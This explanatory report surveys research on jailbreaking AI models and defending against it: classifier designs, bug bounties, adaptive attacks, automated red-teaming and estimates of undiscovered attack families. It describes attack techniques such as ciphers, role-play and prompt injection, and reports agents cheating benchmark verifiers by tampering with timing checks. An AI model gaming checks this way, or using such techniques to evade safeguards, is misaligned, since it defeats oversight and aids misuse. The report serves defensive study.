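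They analysed 32 papers on attacks published over two years and used a cutoff date to separate earlier attacks from later ones. An automated pipeline extracted the skills in each attack. Many skills from different papers were near-duplicates, so the researchers compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, called primitives. This kind of compression represents each skill as a list of numbers *x* and looks for primitives *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, such that

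*x* ≈ *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*d*ₖ

with nearly all of the weights *c* equal to zero. Each skill is then a mixture of a few primitives. A language model wrote a readable description of each primitive.

Dabas and colleagues report that a few of the earlier primitives could explain an unseen attack well, and that the explanations kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills. They then trained models on many combinations of primitives instead of complete attacks. These models resisted unseen attacks substantially better, including multi-turn attacks, and still refused few harmless requests. The range of skills in the training data mattered as well as the number of examples.

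The explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because describing an attack in old terms is much easier than predicting it. Suppose a dictionary has 100 primitives. Once an attack is public, a researcher can describe it as a combination of three of them. Before that, the researcher had 161,700 possible sets of three and could not tell from the dictionary which would work on the next model. A large enough dictionary with general enough entries might also explain almost any elaborate prompt. Researchers could check this by testing how well the same primitives describe harmless stories and games. If the primitives described those equally well, their good fit to later attacks would mean little.

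The training result is better evidence because it directly tests whether a model resists later attacks. It suggests that a developer doesn't have to guess the exact combination of skills in a later attack, as long as training on many other combinations teaches the model something they all share. But the attacks in such a test come from papers whose writers had never seen the defence. Someone attacking the trained model could look for the combinations it handles worst, or for a skill missing from the dictionary.

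### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has tried to cover attacks nobody has reported yet by first defining the harmful content to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier and an output classifier on synthetic data generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

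The training data came from a series of steps:

1. A language model that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests for every category in the constitution, both harmful and harmless.
2. The same model answered them, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Programs varied the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
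4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote further attacks, including long ones and ones with several turns.
5. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless texts, collected from contractors, to limit false positives.

After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. To cover a new kind of harm, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

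Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers partly because of early experiments in which they trained a model to refuse successful red-team attacks. The refusals did not carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. With the classifiers, more varied training data generally improved protection, which fits Dabas and colleagues' finding that the range of skills matters.

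#### The bounty and the held-out attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant got answers to only six across several reports.

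Sharma and colleagues use that participant to illustrate why partial success may not be enough for a difficult project. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and some attackers could fill in gaps themselves.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to sell. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by asking questions vague enough to look harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a programming error that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

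Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. An improved version for chemical weapons raised refusals on the website by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

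Some of these attacks used the same alterations as the training data, so Sharma and colleagues also built a held-out set of 5,681 attacks from techniques and alterations that were not used in the data augmentation. They report that the classifiers block over 95% of these attacks. This is a harder test than a random split, but it doesn't separate attacks by date, because the people who built the training data already knew the held-out techniques. Sharma and colleagues also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as possible, which probably inflates the result somewhat.

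#### The public challenge

Anthropic's public challenge, which opened on 3 February 2025, was closer to a fair test because the attacks came after the training and the attackers could see what worked. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

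The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining one approach without a patch undoing their work.

The methods that worked best bear directly on the hypothesis of Dabas and colleagues because they included old ideas: ciphers, role-play, harmless words standing in for dangerous ones, and prompt injection. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, and had included known jailbreak techniques and combinations of them in the training data. In this case, knowing the families of attack beforehand was not enough to stop the most effective ones, even though every technique they used may have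 been familiar.

#### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design as well as in the training data. The input classifier could miss a harmful request scattered through a longer text, and the output classifier could miss a disguised answer because it wasn't given the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the question. They used their standard input classifier for this without any special training, so the improvement came from the added context.

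They then reduced the amount of computation the system needs. In the final version, a probe on the model's internal activations checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block those exchanges. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they catch more together than either does alone.

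Anthropic tested each design by offering a bounty for jailbreaks that got the model to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious jailbreak gets it to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and a universal one gets it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Cost relative to the earlier system |
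|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The final version clearly costs less to run, and it flagged only 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. The evidence that it protects better is less certain, because serious jailbreaks were so rare. The final version had a single one across 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7, and chance alone would leave one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have produced about 1.7, so a single jailbreak is hardly evidence of an improvement over that system. The questions and the payment rules also changed between some of the bounties.

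A universal jailbreak may exist even if no one finds it during a bounty. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions without a disguise, but 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another, both similar to disguises that had beaten the earlier classifiers. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

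### Attackers who respond to the defence

Testing against a fixed set of old attacks measures how well safeguards hold up against people who copy published attacks. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets. If a defence stops 99 of 100 known attacks, a fixed test would show an attack success rate of 1%, but someone who tried all 100 would find the one that works and could reuse it until the developer noticed.

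In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Splitting attacks by date would not have revealed this problem. Attacks published after a defence was trained are new to it, but most were designed to attack other systems. A date split therefore estimates how well the defence protects against new jailbreaks in general. Only an adaptive test estimates its protection against someone targeting this product. Developers need both estimates because most casual misuse probably relies on jailbreaks that other people found, while a group that wants help with a weapon has reason to design its own.

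An adaptive test can also be too harsh. It may allow attackers unlimited attempts, when a real company would notice thousands of blocked requests and close the account. Anthropic's bounties fall in between, since participants could adapt and knew how the first system was built, but they had limited time and were paid only for certain results. The number of hours or attempts is more informative here than a single success rate because it shows how much work a jailbreak took. In the bounties that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants reported that universal jailbreaks of the earlier system took an average of 27 hours to find. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

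### More computing power on both sides

If attackers can always find a working attack by searching longer, protection depends on how quickly the computing power they need rises as developers train more. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this on two families of open-weight models, one ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and the other from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the models in rounds on attacks found against them, then measured how much computing power an attacker needed to reach a given success rate.

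The results roughly follow a power law,

*A* = *k* × *D*ˢ

where *D* is the computing power spent on this training and *A* is what the attacker must spend to keep the same success rate. If the exponent *s* is 1, the attacker has to double the spending whenever the developer does. The exponent was below 1 for every model size in the main comparison, which gives the attacker the advantage as both sides spend more. With *s* at 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

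Increasing model size helped the defender more than the attacker. Larger models needed fewer attack examples in training, though each took more compute to process, and they often generalised better to a different kind of attack. At a given level of training, attacking them also took more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute than defending them.

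Size alone did not guarantee protection. Without training against attacks, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool on one task than a model less than a fiftieth of its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computing power an attack needs, also found that being larger did not help models equally against all kinds of attack. It tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

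These results are only a rough guide to jailbreaks of commercial models. In six of the seven tasks that Howe and colleagues used, the model sorts texts, for instance into spam and ordinary email. The main attack adds strings of characters chosen with access to the model's internals, which is not how a person looks for a new way to frame a question. The exponent also compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses in total. A developer trains a model once to protect every user, while an attacker may have to repeat the search for each new harmful request unless the jailbreak is universal. Even with an exponent below 1, a developer could make jailbreaks require more compute than most people have.

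### A weaker attacker with better information

Attackers may also use stronger models than those available when the safeguards were trained. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked whether testing a defence against a weak attacker with better information could prepare it for stronger attackers. They studied benchmarks for AI agents, where a program called a verifier checks whether an agent has completed a task. An agent can sometimes cheat by satisfying the verifier without doing the work, for example by tampering with the clock that measures how fast its program runs. Three leading models cheated on 323 of 1,968 tasks, even though they could not read the verifiers' code.

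Zhong and colleagues' method has three agents. A hacker tries to cheat, a fixer changes the verifier to block the trick, and a solver does the task honestly to check that the new verifier still accepts correct work. The cycle then repeats, so the hacker has to find another trick. They used Gemini 3 Flash as the hacker and the fixer, and tested the finished verifiers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. To compensate for being a weaker model, the hacker could read the verifier's code, which the stronger models could not. Fixers working on different tasks could also share their repairs.

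On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell from 76% to zero and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to zero. Much of the difference came from letting the hacker read the code. Claude's rate stayed at 61% when the hacker could not read the code and the fixers did not share repairs, but it fell to zero once the hacker could read the code, even without shared repairs.

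The improvement was smaller on Terminal Bench, where the tasks and the ways of cheating vary more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave it hints about cheats already described publicly, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The new verifiers also accepted only 65% of honest work, down from 76%.

A defence can easily become too strict, as happened on KernelBench. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver for that benchmark with one stored correct answer. The fixers blocked a standard tool that most honest solutions used but this answer didn't. The final verifier stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models. After a repair loosened two of its checks, it accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still stopped every attack in the test.

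Even the zeros come from a non-adaptive test. The researchers generated the KernelBench attacks once and ran the same ones against each version of the verifier, so neither of the stronger models could respond to the final defence. The results show that repairs based on a weak hacker's tricks also covered the tricks that stronger models had found independently. A stronger model might still have found a way through if it had kept trying against the final version.

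Jailbreaks differ from cheats on KernelBench in ways that mostly favour the attacker. A fixer can rewrite the check that a cheat exploits, and honest work is easier to recognise because a program can test each task's result. Developers who defend against jailbreaks have neither advantage. All 100 KernelBench tasks also share one verifier, so one good repair protects them all, whereas a chatbot has to handle requests on every subject.

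The idea of giving the attacker better information does carry over to jailbreaks. A developer can give its own attacker model access to classifier scores, internal activations and private reasoning that outsiders never see, as OpenAI did in part with Atlas. These experiments have not tested whether this access would make up for a weaker attacker. A convincing test would train the safeguards with such an attacker, then have a stronger attacker without the inside information attack the finished system, with enough attempts to learn from its failures.

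## Whether automated search finds what skilled testers find

Generating attacks in advance can replace patching after release only if the developer's own search finds the jailbreaks that outsiders would otherwise find later. The largest public test of this so far took place before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI ran a very large automated search for jailbreaks, and skilled outside testers attacked the same safeguards.

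### What OpenAI's search found

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the search took more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured on Nvidia A100 chips or their equivalent. Running 1,000 such chips at once, it would have taken about 29 days. OpenAI used several methods, including attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The company searched only for universal jailbreaks, which worry it most because it expects a serious cyberattack to take many steps.

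OpenAI then tried its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that an AI agent works through with software tools. A single task can take hundreds of actions, and the safeguards can block any of them, so this is a harder test than getting one forbidden answer. With blocking switched off, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

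The 0% applies to that one jailbreak. OpenAI gives no figure for altered versions of it and doesn't say how many other jailbreaks the search found or how often they succeeded.

The automated search mainly improved the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the next model, says that for GPT-5.6 the company added activation classifiers and improved its coverage of the universal jailbreaks it had found automatically. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 did about as well as GPT-5.5 on a jailbreak test. The monitoring system, which is one of the safeguards, flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases on a deliberately difficult set of examples.

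### What outside testers found

Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They combined human experts with automated methods, and many of them had worked on earlier OpenAI launches. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the launch, but doesn't say how many there were.

UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response to each. The testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. OpenAI gives no success rates for these jailbreaks, so they can't be compared exactly with the 10% its own automated search achieved. Judging by OpenAI's description, though, the testers found stronger jailbreaks than that search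 did in 700,000 GPU hours.

The testers had help that an ordinary attacker would lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the private reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer and might lose several accounts. OpenAI's own search could have used the same information, since OpenAI owns the safeguards, but the company doesn't say whether it did.

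The result shows that OpenAI's own search missed important jailbreaks, but a different automated search might have found them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers used it, or any other automation, on GPT-5.6, so the result isn't a simple comparison of people and machines.

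By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. OpenAI reports no test by UK AISI of the final repairs. Each round of testing after the first covered the repairs made after earlier rounds, and the testers got past the safeguards every time. UK AISI expects more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. In August OpenAI put updated versions of the model into ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) they use the same safeguards as the July release.

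Some harmful requests may work without a jailbreak. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of organisations. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts. SecureBio classified the prompts itself, and OpenAI may have meant to allow some that SecureBio counts as high-risk. Even so, a search for ways around a boundary can't reveal that the boundary is in the wrong place.

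### Recombining known techniques

FAR.AI's comparison of four models, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used a search that needed far fewer resources. The researchers collected jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and broke them down into 67 parts. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others change its setting, disguise it or follow it up. The parts can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

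The researchers tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. Their requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so they worked in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for any domain where it worked on at least half.
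2. They repeated this with 24 new requests for each remaining domain, again keeping the combinations that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on more than three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
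|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 on cyber requests alone. This is the average amount an attacker would pay if they already had FAR.AI's tools and picked combinations at random. Such figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay, because most attackers don't have the tools and a skilled one wouldn't choose at random.

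The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert chose from the same 67 parts but used the most effective ones often and left out those that rarely help. Timm and colleagues also compared how well the two sets of attacks did on each of the two weaker models in each domain. The rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical). They conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already found, but did not uncover different ones.

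That conclusion supports automated search only within a narrow setting. The expert could not invent a new part, had to divide the 500 attempts evenly among the 23 basic strategies, and did not tailor attacks to a particular model. A tester with those freedoms might well have found other weaknesses.

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attempts also leaves a lot of room for undiscovered jailbreaks. Suppose 0.3% of all combinations worked. The chance of missing them in 1,000 independent random draws would be

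0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so a true share of 0.3% is just about compatible with the result. In a space of 100 million combinations, that would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. There may be far fewer, or none, but a sample of this size can't tell.

The judges that scored the answers could also have caused some jailbreaks to be missed. In a check against human labels, they wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just short of the threshold. This would lower the counts for all the models, so it is unlikely to change their order.

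### Why both results on GPT-5.6 can be true

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for a model that UK AISI's testers had broken in every round. The most important reason is probably that FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. Timm and colleagues left out every method that changes an attack in response to the target's answers, because running such a search for thousands of combinations would have cost too much. They note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, where adaptive methods do best. UK AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and had unusually good information to guide the changes.

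The two groups also attacked the model at different times. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, after the launch and after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, so some or all of those may have stopped working. If UK AISI is right that similar jailbreaks remain, a new search by skilled testers should still succeed.

Their tests also measured different things. FAR.AI sent requests through the ordinary interface and scored written answers, sometimes after a scripted follow-up message. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks kept working while the model used tools on a long task. A safeguard that is good at recognising a dangerous answer in a chat can be worse at recognising a dangerous project made up of routine-looking commands.

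The $14,000 estimate is also consistent with UK AISI's result, because the estimate describes one way of searching. If an expert charged $200 an hour and found a jailbreak in ten hours, the jailbreak would cost $2,000. An attacker without an expert might spend far more than $14,000 on random combinations and find nothing.

FAR.AI's earlier round of tests also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, though UK AISI's testers had found one in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't strictly conflict. A clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that the developer has covered the techniques anyone can look up, but it isn't evidence that experts can't break the model. The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that some developers haven't covered even the techniques anyone can look up.

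### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts took to break the two models that Xander Davies mentioned in his talk. The earlier model took ten minutes, while the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new technique. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

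The increase did not extend to all models or all subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent models, and even well-defended models were often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. General ability was only weakly related to resistance to attack, with scores on a standard science test accounting for about 10% of the variation across a set of models. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

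Testers needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and often only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had stopped, because those tests concerned cybersecurity, where safeguards have to let more through, and the testers' inside information may have differed from one test to the next. Universal jailbreaks took longer to find in Anthropic's bounties, in one case 100 hours. Overall, the time needed to jailbreak the best-defended models seems to have grown from minutes to between hours and weeks, depending on the subject and on what the attacker can see.

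None of these comparisons isolates the effect of automated search. Over the same period, developers also added classifiers and safety training and patched jailbreaks faster, and any of these changes could account for most of the extra hours.

### Models released since September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after a new round of automated red-teaming. OpenAI also checked that the new model resisted the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

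Part of that gap may come from how OpenAI chose the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. The cyber tests may have the same bias if OpenAI built them in a similar way. OpenAI took half of the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker that supplied no training data, to check whether the protection generalises. It also reports an improvement against attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. Both tests provide better evidence than a test on familiar attacks, but all of the attackers were OpenAI's own.

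An outside test of prompt injection allows a rare comparison between a developer's attacker and other people's attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks collected from its competitions in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or roughly 3.5-fold. OpenAI reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold.

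On these figures, training against GPT-Red also protected Astra from attacks that GPT-Red didn't write, but the improvement was much smaller. The two tests use different scenarios, and the conversion to single attempts is crude, so the exact ratio means little. Gray Swan's attacks were older than Astra and nobody had adapted them to it, so an injection designed specifically for Astra would probably succeed more often.

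Anthropic's Fable 5.1, also released in September, did worse than Fable 5 against the one-message persuasion attack in the red-team study.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra, but its September report covers attacks the model carried out without permission in simulations, rather than users getting past the safeguards.

### Whether attacks run out

If the number of jailbreaks were limited, a long enough search would find most of them. Computer scientists have had a similar argument about ordinary software. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws makes a program noticeably safer. Finding a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one, which is unlikely if the program has many. He examined records of published flaws and found no clear sign that the number left to find was falling. Announcing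 a flaw also helps criminals attack people who haven't installed the patch.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD. Reports of flaws in its oldest code did decline over the years, which suggests that fewer were left to find. But the decline was slow, and half of those old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years.

A company that hosts its own model avoids the problem that worried Rescorla, because a patch reaches every user at once. But it has less reason than a software vendor to expect the supply of jailbreaks to shrink, because its patches often leave the underlying weakness in place and each new model can add more.

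A small invented example shows how much the new weaknesses matter. Suppose a model has 80 undiscovered weaknesses, and before each release the developer finds and fixes a fifth of those that remain. After five releases about 26 are left, since

80 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 26

If each new model also adds ten weaknesses, the total falls towards 50 and levels off, because removing a fifth of 50 only offsets the ten added. To reduce the total further, the developer has to search more thoroughly or build models that add fewer weaknesses.

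Whether attacks run out also depends on whether one counts individual prompts or attack families. Individual prompts will never run out in practice, since FAR.AI's 67 parts alone give more than 100 million combinations, but attack families might. The expert and the random search in FAR.AI's test hit the same weak points, which suggests there may be few of them, though both drew on the same parts. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours in UK AISI's tests is also consistent with easy attacks becoming scarcer. However, the testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 in every round. If OpenAI published how long each round took, a steady increase would suggest that the supply of attacks was shrinking, while a flat trend would suggest that the repairs were barely reducing it.

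### Estimating how many families remain unfound

A developer could use capture-recapture to estimate how many attack families its searches have missed. Biologists sometimes use this method when they can't count all the fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose an automated search finds 40 families, human testers working separately find 20, and 10 of the families are on both lists. The machine found half of the families that the people found. If it is equally good at finding all the others, it has found half of everything, so there should be 80 families in all:

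40 × 20 / 10 = 80

Together the two searches found 40 + 20 − 10 = 50, which leaves 30 that nobody has found.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 100 with 8 families in common and 67 with 12, so a little luck changes it a great deal. The overlap also depends on how finely the developer divides attacks into families. If a machine used one cipher and a person used another, they found the same thing only if the developer counts both ciphers as one family. Counting them separately shrinks the overlap and raises the estimated total.

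The most serious difficulty is that the two searches may share blind spots. Suppose there are actually 180 families. For 80 of them, the machine has a 50% chance of finding each one, and the people have an independent 25% chance. Neither can find any of the other 100, perhaps because those exploit an ability that nobody has thought of testing. On average, the machine finds 40 families, the people find 20, and 10 of these are the same. The developer gets the same numbers as before and again estimates 80 families in total, but 130 are still unfound instead of 30.

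Even partial blind spots can distort the estimate. If some families are easy for both searches to find and others are hard for both, the two lists will contain mostly the easy ones. The lists will then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. This is likely with jailbreaks because people learn from published attacks, developers train attacker models on many of the same attacks, and both people and models tend to concentrate on the kinds of harm named in their instructions. In FAR.AI's test, the expert and the random search built attacks from the same parts, so a large overlap between them would be almost no evidence about attacks built from other parts.

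The estimate can also be too high, because the lists will overlap very little if machines are good at finding strange strings of characters and people are good at gradual conversations. To reduce both errors, a developer could compare three or more searches that work as differently as possible, such as those by an attacker with access to the model's internals, a group of security professionals and participants in a public bounty.

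The overlap between what automated search and human testers find is informative only if both attack the same version of the safeguards. If the developer first fixes the jailbreaks its automated search found, the testers can no longer find them, and the overlap falls towards zero however similar the two searches are. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 between rounds, which was sensible for safety but makes its results unsuitable for measuring this overlap. A developer could instead keep an unrepaired copy for testers to attack in private, and publish how many of the jailbreak families they found had already been found by its automated search.

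## Limiting what an undiscovered jailbreak can achieve

If no search finds every jailbreak, a developer can still try to make the remaining ones less useful to attackers. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some prompt can get past any finite set of guardrails, however large. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems. It doesn't show how to find the prompt or how much work the search would take. Vassilev therefore recommends limiting the damage from a successful attack and recovering quickly, as well as constant red-teaming and updates. He wants finding a new exploit to take more resources than attackers have.

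### The chain-of-steps argument

OpenAI also relies on making attacks take more effort. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it argues that a model gives meaningful help with cyberattacks only over "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model does the work less well and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. OpenAI therefore searched only for universal jailbreaks. It has large attacks in mind, such as breaking into industrial control systems, exploiting a flaw that spreads by itself through widely used software, or a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems.

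As an illustration, take an attack that needs 50 requests, each with an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that all 50 get through is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

This assumes that a single block ends the attack. If the attacker can reword a blocked request and carry on from the same point, each step takes about 1.1 tries on average, and the whole attack takes about 56 requests instead of 50. The number of requests then grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than exponentially. Blocks protect much better when they have consequences. In the same example, a developer that closed an account at its third blocked request would stop about 90% of attackers before they finished, though some would continue from another account.

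The safeguards also have to cover the steps that matter. OpenAI lets ordinary users debug code and look for vulnerabilities with the model's help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* that defensive requests involve much of the same work as an attack. He thinks, though, that the need for many steps probably made Amazon's finding about Fable 5 harmless in practice. Attackers can also use another company's model for some steps, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* warns. The chance of completing the attack rises to about 12% if only 20 of the 50 steps are checked, and to 59% if only five are.

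Better models may also need fewer actions to finish an attack, which would give safeguards fewer chances to stop it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra turned recent browser flaws into working exploits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text.

### Why a universal jailbreak breaks the chain

Two systems can block the same share of requests but differ greatly in how often they stop an attack that needs many requests. In the first system, each request has an independent 90% chance of getting through. In the second, 90% of jailbreaks work on every request and the rest work on none. An attacker who picks a jailbreak at random completes an attack of 50 requests 0.5% of the time against the first system and 90% of the time against the second. A universal jailbreak makes real safeguards behave more like the second system, because a jailbreak that gets the first request through will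 probably work on the next one.

In OpenAI's CyberGym test, blocking cut the best jailbreak's success rate from 83% to 10%, which gives some support to the chain argument. If a typical task took 200 actions and the checks were independent, the jailbreak must have got past each check about 99% of the time, so a 1% chance of being stopped at each action would prevent most long tasks.

The jailbreaks that UK AISI found are evidence against relying on this, because some of them kept working through long tasks.

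### Checking activations and answers

An attacker can reword a request in many ways, but the answer still has to contain something the attacker can use. Safeguards that examine the answer, or the model's internal activations while it writes, therefore depend less on the form of the attack. When the activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block the answer.

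These classifiers still learn from examples. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) cautions that probes may perform poorly on new or complex cases. The best published results for GPT-5.6 are in biology, where OpenAI tested its safeguards on six tasks based on scenarios of novel threats. In early results, the safeguards flagged 93.5% of the red-teamers' key prompts.

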